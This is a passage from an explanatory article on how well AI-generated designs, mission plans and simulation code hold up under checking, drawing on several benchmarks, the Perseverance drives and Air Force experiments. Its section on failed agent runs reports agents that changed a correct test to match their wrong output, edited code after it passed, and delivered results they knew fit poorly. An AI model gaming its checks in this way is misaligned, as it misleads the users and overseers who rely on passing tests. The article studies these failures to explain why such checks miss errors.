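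A bare shape also doesn't specify the material or the manufacturing process. The same bracket bends about three times as far in aluminium as in steel, and each process limits what can be made. For example, a rotating cutter leaves rounded inside corners, and a moulded part needs slightly sloping sides to come out of the mould. Some design formats can store the material and process, but the mesh files that people usually share for 3D printing describe little more than a surface made of triangles.

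### Decorated objects in a simulated drop

Generative AI can also weaken a sound shape. *MechStyle* (Faruqi, Nisser and colleagues, 2025), an MIT-led project, studied tools that change the look of an existing 3D model from a text prompt. The researchers took 30 popular printable objects, all strong enough in their original form, and applied six styles to each, such as "brick", "cactus" and "crochet". They then simulated dropping the 180 results from 1.5 m onto a hard floor.

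Only 25.55% of the restyled designs stayed structurally sound. Whether a design survived depended on both the object and the style. A pen holder in the brick style had a peak stress four times what its plastic can take, but it survived in the "green" style, which barely altered its shape. A phone stand, which was thicker than the pen holder, survived in the brick style.

MechStyle runs the drop simulation during the decoration. The decorating software moves each point of the surface a little at a time, over 200 steps. Where the simulated stress is high, MechStyle shrinks the movement. In the simplest version, it multiplies the movement by

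1 − (stress at the point / critical stress)

so a point at half the critical stress moves half as far, and a point at 90% moves a tenth as far. A stricter version freezes any point whose stress reaches the highest value found in the original object. One drop simulation takes nearly five minutes, so running it at every step would take more than 15 hours. MechStyle instead simulates at selected steps, for example when a thin or highly stressed area has changed noticeably.

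Faruqi and colleagues tried twelve combinations of these methods. The share of sound objects rose to between 80.2% and 100%, and three combinations reached 100%. They found no statistically significant loss in how well the objects matched the requested style.

Faruqi and colleagues used the same simulation to guide the decoration and to grade the result. A score of 100% therefore shows that MechStyle controls the stress in that simulation, but not that the objects would survive real drops. The team printed several examples in a different plastic from the simulated one, but reports only simulated drops. The simulation also treats the plastic as equally strong in every direction, while many printed objects split more easily between their layers. The team acknowledges that printing method, printer settings and actual use can cause failures that the analysis does not cover.

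The failure threshold is also unclear. For the first experiment, the paper gives it as the plastic's yield stress, 45.6 MPa, but later says the experiments used 20% of the yield strength, which would be about 9 MPa. At the lower threshold, some objects counted as broken would be stressed well below the point where the plastic yields. The comparison with and without feedback is still informative if both used the same threshold, but the 26% figure should not be read as a prediction of how many decorated objects would break when dropped.

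### When a search exploits the simulator

Using one simulator to both improve and grade designs also risks overrating them. Every simulator has errors, and a search for the highest score tends to pick designs whose scores are inflated by those errors, even if the errors are random. If 1,000 designs are equally good and the simulator's errors follow a normal distribution, the winner's score will on average be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations. With ten designs the figure is about 1.5, so the winner's score is less reliable when the search is larger.

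Systematic errors are worse, because a search can find them and build the whole design around them. A well-known example comes from topology optimisation, the method behind the structures task that o4-mini tried to shortcut. The software divides a space into thousands of small squares and chooses which to fill to make the stiffest structure from a given amount of material. Basic versions often fill whole regions with a checkerboard of solid and empty squares, which would be nearly useless in a real structure because the solid squares touch only at their corners.

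The checkerboard scores well in the simulation because of how the simulator connects its squares. Each square is one simple four-cornered element, and neighbouring elements share corner points, so each corner joins two diagonally opposite solid squares. If the whole pattern stretches uniformly, the forces from those two squares cancel exactly at the corner. Uniform stretching therefore satisfies the equations, and the checkerboard appears to have half the stiffness of solid material, which is the most that any real arrangement filling half the space could achieve.

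For heat flow, the size of the error has an exact formula. If the two kinds of square have conductivities k₁ and k₂, the coarse calculation and the true value for a large checkerboard are

Calculated: (k₁ + k₂)/2

True: √(k₁ · k₂)

Optimisation software usually gives empty squares a tiny value instead of zero to keep the equations solvable. EngDesign's structures tasks set the stiffness of empty squares to 10⁻⁸ of the solid value. With the same ratio for conductivity, the simulator calculates a conductivity half that of solid material. The true conductivity is one ten-thousandth that of solid material, so the simulator overestimates it by a factor of 5,000.

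The usual remedy is a filter that averages over neighbouring squares, so the optimiser gains nothing from a fine alternating pattern. The task that o4-mini got wrong specifies a filter with a radius of 0.3, or about 11 squares. Rerunning the optimiser on a finer mesh without a filter doesn't help, because it tends to produce a checkerboard with smaller squares. But if an engineer keeps the finished layout and recalculates its stiffness with many elements in each square, the calculated stiffness falls sharply.

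## Generated mission plans

A mission plan lists actions and when to take them, such as which satellite photographs which city at what time, or where a rover turns. A plan can fail even if every action is possible on its own, because the actions have to work in sequence.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AstroAgentBench*, a test of AI agents on space mission planning, give the rule for how long a satellite needs to turn from one target to the next. For a turn long enough to reach full speed, it is

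turning time = θ/ω + ω/α

where θ is the angle, ω the fastest turning rate and α the angular acceleration. Suppose a satellite has to turn 30°, with a top rate of 1° per second and an acceleration of 0.5° per second squared. The turn takes 30 + 2 = 32 seconds. If the satellite then needs 5 seconds to stop shaking, a plan that leaves 35 seconds between two photographs fails, even though both targets are in view at the right times.

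The order of actions matters too. Suppose a satellite's battery holds at most 100 Wh and starts at 60 Wh. Taking photographs will use 80 Wh and sunlight will add 40 Wh, which leaves 20 Wh in total. If the satellite charges first, the battery rises to 100 Wh and then falls to 20 Wh. If it takes the photographs first, the battery runs out partway through.

A program can check a plan's timing, geometry, resources and order from the plan and its data files. But a plan also depends on real-world conditions, such as a clear sky over the city or sand that will hold the rover's weight, and checking those takes information from the location itself.

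### Satellite plans with an outside verifier

AstroAgentBench has seven families of tasks, and Wang and colleagues tested agents on five held-out cases from each. An agent gets a written brief, data files and scientific software, and has two hours to write its own planning program and deliver a plan. It can run a verifier on its drafts.

After the run, an external verifier checks the delivered plan. It first tests whether it can read the file, then whether the times, geometry and use of resources are possible, which for most families means recalculating the satellites' orbits. An invalid plan scores zero, and a valid one gets a score out of 100 for how much it achieves, such as how many sites the satellites photograph. The table compares the average scores of five agents with those of the best specialised planning program for each case.

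| What the plan must do | Weakest agent | Best agent | Best specialised program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph up to 1,970 sites with a fleet of satellites | 36.4 | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| Share ground antennas among spacecraft for a week | 37.5 | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Choose photographs that do not conflict | 37.5 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Design a fleet that sees each target often enough | 0 | 76.5 | 71.0 |
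| Add satellites that relay signals | 0 | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| Cover whole regions in strips | 17.7 | 73.2 | 86.4 |
| Photograph sites from two or more angles, for 3D images | 0 | 68.9 | 96.1 |

The best agent beat the specialised programs in four families. These programs follow a fixed method, while a good agent can adapt its search to the case. In the fleet design task, for example, one agent started removing satellites once further observations no longer improved the main score. However, the programs don't necessarily find the best possible plan, and with only five cases per family, a lead of one or three points is weak evidence that the agent is better.

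GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 produced valid plans in all 35 cases, but a valid plan can still be useless. To produce 3D images, a satellite fleet must take overlapping photographs of the same site, close together in time, with similar detail and the right difference in angle. Each photograph Kimi K2.6 planned was possible on its own, but the photographs seldom formed usable pairs, and its average score on this task was 0.25 out of 100. Across all 175 runs, 12.6% ended with an invalid plan and another 9.1% with a valid plan that scored zero.

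Part of the trouble with 3D images came from the documentation, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge was ambiguous about the sign of the sideways camera angle. If an agent treats a positive angle as left and the verifier treats it as right, the agent will aim at the wrong side of the satellite's track.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 26 valid plans, but its low averages don't always mean poor planning. On the first task in the table, it scored between 70.9 and 74.5 in four of five cases. The verifier read the fifth schedule as empty and scored it zero, which lowered the average to 58.5. In one 3D imaging case, the agent worked out the task from the data files alone and invented an output format. Its own checking program found no issues, but the official verifier rejected the file.

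The agents that did well usually used the verifier to correct their models of the physics. In one fleet design case, the verifier reported a camera angle of 30.041°, above the 30° limit, and Claude Opus 4.6 switched to a more accurate orbit model and ended up with a valid fleet of ten satellites. It ran the verifier about 14 times per fleet design case and had the best score of the five agents on those cases. It never ran the verifier in the regional coverage cases, where its average score was 21.2.

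However, running the verifier is not enough. MiniMax M2.7 ran it about 19 times per relay case and still scored zero on all five. Wang and colleagues report that the model sometimes stopped as soon as a plan was feasible, even if the plan relayed nothing.

An agent that corrects its orbit model against a verifier also adopts the verifier's simplifications. AstroAgentBench, for example, checks whether the sun is high enough for a 3D photograph but lists no check for clouds. Wang and colleagues recommend against relying directly on current agents for real missions.

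### Good strategies without a working trajectory

An earlier generation of models did much worse on a harder space problem. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026) tested them on GTOC 12, the 2023 edition of the Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition. Ships must leave Earth in 2035 or later, place mining machines on asteroids chosen from a list of 60,000, and bring the mined material back by 2050. Teams of specialists normally get about four weeks to solve a GTOC problem.

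An asteroid yields at most 10 kg a year. The size of the fleet depends on the average mass M, in kilograms, that each ship collects:

number of ships ≤ 2 × exp(0.004 × M), up to 100

An average of 100 kg per ship allows only two ships, while a full fleet of 100 requires an average of about 978 kg. One asteroid can yield at most 150 kg in 15 years, so a ship must collect from at least seven asteroids to reach 978 kg. A sensible strategy is to place many machines early and collect the material late.

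Turning that strategy into trajectories is much harder. A ship can have a mass of up to 3,000 kg, but its engine produces only 0.6 N of thrust, about the weight of a small egg on Earth. The ship must match each asteroid's position and velocity without running out of propellant.

None of the agents' attempts passed the competition's official validator. del Campo and colleagues therefore scored the strategies separately. Experts who had worked on the competition problem wrote 26 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the plan puts machines in place early and whether it filters out asteroids that are too costly to reach. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged 100 plans from each model. The average rose from 9.3 for GPT-4-Turbo to 21.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The paper's abstract gives 17.2 as the top figure, but in the results that is Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.)

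A plan can earn nearly all of these points without containing a trajectory that a ship could fly. To see what went wrong in turning a strategy into a trajectory, del Campo and colleagues took the 20 best drafts by Gemini 2.5 Pro and let the agent try to repair each one up to 20 times. The most serious errors were in the units. The agent mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds, or took distances from a software library without converting them.

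In one kind of failure, the agent gave distances in astronomical units (about 150 million km each) to a routine that required kilometres, so the routine couldn't find an orbit between the two points. The agent concluded that the launch window was too narrow and widened it, which cannot fix a unit error. It rarely printed the values to find the error.

The agent kept adding an empty line to the end of its solution file, which crashed the validator, so some failures had nothing to do with spaceflight. The repair experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they don't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have got further with its better strategies.

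The strategy scores also depend on the judge. In a smaller test with ten plans per model, o3's plans averaged 19.6 out of 26 when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged them and 13.2 when GPT-5 did. Two of the four judges ranked o3's plans highest, and the other two preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Presentation also affected the scores. The model o1 often wrote its plan as numbered code comments, and the judge gave those plans zero, which may explain much of o1's average of 5.5. The rise from 9.3 to 21.2 is probably too large to be an effect of the judge, but small differences between models mean little.

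AstroAgentBench tested newer models than the asteroid study, but its satellites coast along their orbits, while the asteroid ships must steer under weak thrust for years. The difference between no valid plans in the asteroid study and 35 out of 35 in AstroAgentBench therefore shouldn't be attributed only to better models.

### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed AI-planned routes across the rim of Jezero Crater on Mars. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA, planned them with Anthropic's Claude models. Signals take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover from Earth in real time. Human planners normally draw a route as a chain of waypoints, send it to the rover, and find out later how the drive went.

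Two accounts describe the process: JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Both organisations took part, and Anthropic sells the model. Put together, the accounts give these steps:

1. JPL's engineers gave Claude background material from years of driving the rover.
2. Claude analysed images from an orbiter and slope data from elevation maps. It looked for bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features that matter for a safe route.
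3. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own waypoints and revised them.
4. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format for driving Mars rovers.
5. The engineers ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables (the readings a rover reports about itself).
6. The engineers reviewed the route and made small changes.
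7. They sent the plan to Mars. The rover drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second, which took two and a half hours.

The rover did some of the planning itself. Its AutoNav system uses the rover's cameras to steer around obstacles between waypoints, though it cannot plan far ahead. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover comparing possible paths as it drove. A waypoint route can therefore be slightly wrong and still result in a safe drive.

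The two accounts differ on what information Claude had. JPL says Claude used the same images and data as human planners. Anthropic says human planners use images from space and from the rover's cameras, but Claude had not seen the ground-level images. At one narrow corridor, these showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly, and the engineers divided the route there more finely than Claude had.

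This missing information mattered more than the small edit suggests, because sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did Spirit in 2009. Claude could not have obtained the information by repeatedly criticising its own waypoints, because orbital images don't show the view from the ground.

The digital twin has a similar limit, because it can predict only hazards that its terrain model contains. JPL says the twin was used to make sure that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic describes a broader check that also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route. If the map omits a ripple, the virtual rover drives over smooth ground, and all 500,000 variables can look normal because they describe the simulated rover and don't measure the map's accuracy.

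The two drives show that an AI-written route can go through a real planning process with only minor changes. They can't show how often Claude would plan a dangerous route, because two drives are too few and both also relied on human edits and AutoNav. Neither account compares the AI's route with one a human planner drew for the same ground. JPL's engineers forecast that working this way will halve the planning time.

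### Air Force plans and the weather

Military planners also face an opponent and have much less time to check their plans. In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of simulation experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Six companies and one Air Force team built planning tools for each of the last two experiments, and military personnel solved the same kinds of problems for comparison.

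| | DASH-2, July 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Choose a weapon system for a given target | Plan a whole course of action |
| Time for people | About 16 minutes for three options | About 19 minutes |
| Time for tools | About 8 seconds for ten options | Under a minute |
| Reported quality | On a par with people | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |

After DASH-2, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the tools' options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He described the errors as subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a cloudy day. The weapon may suit the target and be within range, so the error is easy to miss unless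 someone compares the sensor with the forecast. The general blamed the two-week development period, which left no time to build in enough checks.

The official account sounds more positive. Henley's article for the Air Force, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software's accuracy was on a par with human performance. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because people also make mistakes in these exercises. Without the human error rate, readers can't tell from this comparison how good the software is.

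According to Henley, a single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two of the companies each generated over 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. Of 6,000 options, 1,800 would be invalid at the lower rate and 600 at 90%. Nobody can review an option every 0.6 seconds, so people have to rely on the tool's ranking to decide which options to look at. The battle managers got ranked lists, often with reasons, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. But a ranking that ignores cloud can put the infrared weapon at the top, where a busy reviewer may accept it.

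### What the 97% in DASH-3 measures

In the DASH-3 figures, the machines appear to have done much better than the humans. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, as saying that the best tool reached 97% "viability and tactical validity". The figure for the human options was 48%.

Ohlund added several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, spacecraft and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had about 20 pages of new material to remember and one hour to solve the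 problems.

The tools had the same material, but the team behind the best one had reworked all of it beforehand, including the spreadsheets and written guidance. This preparation is legitimate, and a real planning office could do it too. But the 97% reflects both the tool and the work of the people who organised its data. Software given the same briefing in its raw form might do worse.

Comparing the best tool with the human participants as a group also favours the machines, for the same reason that the winner of a design search tends to be overrated. If all seven tools had a true rate of 85% and the judges looked at 30 options from each, the best of the seven would score about 94% on average. These numbers are invented, since the Air Force has not published how many options the judges assessed or how the other tools scored. Only a much larger effect could explain the whole gap to the participants'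 48%, so the best tool probably did outperform them on these problems, but how a typical tool did is unknown.

Henley's article also doesn't name the people who judged whether plans were viable or give their criteria. The Shadow Operations Center, the Air Force unit in Las Vegas that hosts the experiments, analyses the results itself and passes them on to Air Force leaders, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. That description dates from the first two experiments. If the same arrangement applied to DASH-3, the unit was assessing an event in which it had entered its own team. An outside panel that didn't know which plans came from people would have made the result much more convincing.

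The word "viable" can also cover plans that still need work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described some of the AI outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This is consistent with the 97% figure, because an option may be basically sound but lack details that someone has to add before it is used. The Air Force lists generating courses of action as one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

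DASH-3 also did not settle the problem with the weather. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that weather was not a primary focus. A tool could therefore score very well in DASH-3 and still propose an infrared weapon despite cloud cover.

The experiments may provide little evidence about language models in any case. Ohlund reported that his team saw no "hallucinations" (invented or irrelevant outputs) and mentioned language models as a particular risk, which suggests that some tools used them. In an interview for *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack* (Osborn, 2026), he listed language models among the technologies the programme had explored, while a colleague stressed that much of the work was solid ordinary programming. Defense and Munitions reports an announcement by the company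 Raft that its DASH system combined AI agents with language models. But Raft showed that system at a different Las Vegas site, which hosted the first DASH experiment, so it was probably not one of the tools described here.

The Air Force has not named the companies in DASH-3 or explained how the winning tool worked. It could have been a language model that read the briefing, or a conventional search program that used a prepared table of weapons and targets. The two would fail in different ways. A conventional program with no field for cloud cover will always leave it out, while a language model may account for it in one plan but not the next.

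A larger follow-up took place in May 2026. The analysis was still under way in July, and Ohlund said the first trends were faster decisions and potentially more viable options for commanders (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*).

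## Why an AI's own checks miss its errors

In one of the satellite cases, an agent wrote its own program to check its plan. The program found no issues, but the official verifier then rejected the plan. Agents often test their own work like this, and a user who sees that the tests passed may reasonably trust the result. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines whether such tests are good evidence that the work is correct.

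A follow-up to *FEM-Bench* (2025) tests language models on 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis that are harder than the introductory ones in the original benchmark. The programs have to simulate, for example, metal that deforms permanently, thin plates that bend, and structures that vibrate. Each task asks for one Python function and specifies its inputs, outputs and mathematical method in detail, so missing information probably explains few of the errors.

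Fifteen models each did two jobs. The first was to write a function in a single pass, without being able to run any code. The function counted as correct if its outputs matched a reference program's on every prescribed input. The second job was to write tests for such a function. A test counted as working only if it accepted the reference program and rejected faulty versions that the researchers had prepared. Each model had five attempts at each task.

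| Model | Correct programs | Working tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

The best coder, Claude Fable 5.1, ranked eighth of the 15 models at writing tests, while GPT-5.6 Luna was a mediocre coder but ranked third at writing tests. On two of the plate-bending tasks, Fable wrote a correct program in all five attempts but no working tests. Seven models, including Fable and GPT-6 Astra, wrote only working tests for the Specht triangle, an element for modelling thin plates, but the 15 models together wrote only four correct versions of the element in 75 attempts.

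### One success in three or three in three

Hamdi and colleagues use two measures of what happens when a model tries the same task three times. Pass@3 estimates the probability that at least one of the three attempts succeeds. Pass^3 estimates the probability that all three succeed. If c of the five trials succeeded, the estimates are

Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3) / C(5, 3)

Pass^3 = C(c, 3) / C(5, 3)

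where C(a, 3) is the number of ways to pick three things from a. There are ten ways to pick three trials from five. Suppose three of the five trials succeeded. Every group of three then contains at least one success, because only two trials failed, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten groups consists entirely of successes, so Pass^3 is 10%.

| Successes in five trials | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
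| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Six of the models also worked as agents that could run and revise code. In SimpleAgent, the simpler of two harnesses, Claude Opus 5 reached a Pass@3 of 96.5% and a Pass^3 of 77.1%. It solved 13 of the 17 tasks every time and the other four between one and three times out of five. Those four tasks explain the gap, because they get almost full credit under Pass@3 and almost none under Pass^3.

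The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three attempts is right. A user without a reference program has little besides the agent's own tests to judge by.

Running code made most, but not all, models more reliable. GPT-5.6 Luna's Pass@3 rose from 70.6% in a single pass to 80.6% with SimpleAgent, but its Pass^3 stayed at about 38%. The second harness, OpenHands, offered many more tools, including a web browser. It produced the highest Pass^3 of any single agent, 78.8% with Claude Opus 5, but 83 of its 510 runs hit a token or time limit before submitting anything.

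### How 249 wrong programs passed their agents' checks

Across both harnesses, the agents submitted 926 programs, and 249 (27%) failed the benchmark. The agent had checked its work in some way in all 249 cases. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the weaknesses in those checks into six kinds, and one run can have several.

| What was wrong with the checks | Share of the 249 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
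| Inadequate coverage | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
| Generic consistency checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took general properties, such as a symmetric stiffness matrix, as confirmation that its program was correct |
| Tests that share the code's error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both the program and the expected results |
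| Test changed to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a program that had passed its tests, and the new version gave a negative total for plastic strain |
| Tests too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

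The first two kinds usually occurred together. At least one of them applied to 220 of the runs, and both applied to 137.

A made-up bug shows how a program can pass such checks and still be wrong. A finite element program treats each brick-shaped element as a stretched or skewed copy of a standard cube, and a matrix J describes the distortion. To calculate strains, the program uses the inverse of J to convert slopes from the standard cube to the real element. Suppose the code swaps the rows and columns of J by mistake.

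- On a cube aligned with the axes, only the diagonal of J is non-zero, so swapping rows and columns changes nothing. Every test on such a cube passes, however precise it is.
- The stiffness matrix is the integral of BᵀDB over the element, where B turns displacements into strains and D turns strains into stresses. If D is symmetric, this product is symmetric for any B at all. Checking the symmetry therefore can't detect a wrong B.
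- The determinant of J, which gives the element's volume, is the same after the swap, so a volume check passes even on a skewed element.

The strains are wrong on skewed elements, and real parts usually need some of them. GLM-5.2 checked the symmetry of the stiffness matrix, the response to rigid-body motion, and the determinant for a unit cube. Its program still failed on the distorted mesh, as GPT-5.6 Sol's had.

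Tests that share the code's error are harder to improve, because more of them won't help. Take a metal with a stiffness E of 200,000 MPa and a hardening parameter H of 20,000 MPa, where H is defined as the rise in yield stress per unit of plastic strain. Once the metal yields, its stress rises with total strain at a rate of

E·H / (E + H) = 18,182 MPa

A model that takes H to be this rate uses 20,000 MPa, which is 10% too high. If it calculates its expected results with the same reading, the program and the tests agree to the last digit at every load. (These numbers are invented, but Kimi K3's mistake was of this type, and its program failed four of the benchmark's five checks.)

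Changing the test to fit the result is different because the check worked and the agent overruled it. The agents that noticed a poor fit to their measurements and delivered it anyway did much the same. The late edits are partly due to the harness. Fourteen of the 15 happened in SimpleAgent, which accepted a submission if the most recent code had run without an error but didn't require the submitted program to be the version the agent had tested.

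AI models assigned all these labels, using categories that the researchers helped define by reading more than 20 of the runs. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each read the record of every failed run alongside the reference program. They chose identical sets of labels in 104 cases, and GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145. For the coverage label, the published agreement statistic implies that any two judges agreed about 83% of the time, compared with 57% by chance. The label percentages are therefore approximate, and they describe only failed runs, so nobody knows how many agents with correct programs had tested them just as narrowly.

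### A separate tester

Asking a model for tests after it has written the code seems to make the tests more likely to share the code's errors. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests language models generated after faulty code detected 14% of the faults, significantly fewer than independently generated tests did. Asking in a new conversation, where the model can't see the code, may not be enough to prevent shared errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

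Hamdi and colleagues tried dividing the work between two different models. One writes the program, and the other writes tests from the task description. The tester can run the compiled program but has no access to the source code or the coder's conversation. It keeps its tests from one version to the next and sends the coder written feedback with the names of the failed tests. Only the tester can approve the final version, so late edits no longer get through without its approval.

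| Coder | Tester | Correct programs | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | 92.9% | 97.6% | 88.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 88.2% | 91.8% | 84.7% |

The first row has the highest Pass@3 and Pass^3 in the study. Fable is the tester in that row, even though it had done much worse than Astra when writing tests on its own.

In one run, Fable wrote a program for rubber-like materials that undergo large deformations. Its first version matched a known solution for uniform stretching to within about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, but it failed seven of 15 tests when Astra tried other loads and meshes. A first correction reduced the failures to four. Astra then shifted the whole boundary sideways, which should have moved every point by the same distance, but the point inside moved by a different distance. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative and corrected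 it, and the third version passed all 27 tests and the benchmark. Very general checks like the sideways shift can therefore expose real errors, and they are weak evidence only when an agent treats passing them as proof.

Hamdi and colleagues call this experiment exploratory. Its main weakness is that they never ran Astra or Fable as a single agent in SimpleAgent. The available baselines are single-pass Pass^3 scores of 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable, from runs in which neither model could execute code, so some of the gain to 88.8% may come from running code at all. Among the six models tested both ways, SimpleAgent's effect on Pass^3 ranged from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of 39. The researchers also designed the division of labour after studying failures on the same 17 tasks. They recommend comparing it with single agents that have the same computing budget.

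The tester eventually approved all 170 programs, but 16 of them (9.4%) were wrong. Fifteen of the 16 came from two tasks, the Specht triangle itself and a plate-bending task in which the coder has to write the triangle without help. Earlier in the study, all the tests that both models wrote for the triangle worked, but those tests had to reject faults that the researchers had planted. As testers, the models approved eight wrong versions out of ten. A test that catches planted faults may miss the ones that a model actually makes. The task description may also be at fault when nearly every model fails the same task, though the few correct versions show that the task can be solved.

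### What a second approval is worth

The value of a checker depends on how many errors it misses. Suppose 10% of designs are wrong and a checker passes every correct one. Out of 1,000 designs, it passes the 900 correct ones and some of the 100 wrong ones. If m is the share of wrong designs it misses, then

share of passed designs that are wrong = 100m / (900 + 100m)

| Share of errors missed | Wrong designs passed | Share of passed designs that are wrong |
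| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 30% | 30 | 3.2% |
| 60% | 60 | 6.3% |
| 100% | 100 | 10% |

A check that misses 10% of errors removes most of the risk, but if it misses 60%, a design that passes is still more than half as likely to be wrong as an unchecked one.

A second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If 100 of 1,000 designs are wrong and each of two checkers misses ten of them, only one wrong design on average gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but all ten do when they miss the same ones. Either way, the user sees two approvals for each design that passes and can't tell whether the checkers miss the same errors.

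### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Long before language models existed, engineers relied on separately written programs making unrelated errors. In N-version programming, several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Some engineers also proposed testing safety software by running two versions and accepting any output that matched.

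*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of the idea. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the project with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference version.

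The programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the inputs. Their statistics imply that unrelated errors would have produced only about 126 such coincidences. One pair shows how strong the effect could be. A version from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number of joint failures would have been

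1,000,000 × 0.002297 × 0.000936 ≈ 2

They failed together 325 times.

Some of the shared errors were simple gaps in reasoning. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points and check whether it is 0° or 180°. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. One explanation they suggest is that compilers and ordinary testing tend to remove the errors peculiar to one programmer, leaving the subtle misconceptions that many people have. If the same applies to agents, the errors that survive an agent's own tests are the ones a second agent is most likely to share.

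Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They say that their result may not extend to other programs, and that several versions can still be more reliable than one, though less reliable than they would be if their errors were unrelated.

### The same experiment with AI agents

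In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the million-input test, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance.

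Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. Under the specification, each program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 5 around the origin contains the points (−5, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 1), but the circle through them has a radius of 13. A program with this error would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by agents from several competing companies.

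Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes among three. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is a useful strategy. However, one program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and any two better programs can outvote it. Without that program, single versions average about 173 failures, so voting did much less against the shared mistakes. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

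### Shared errors among language models

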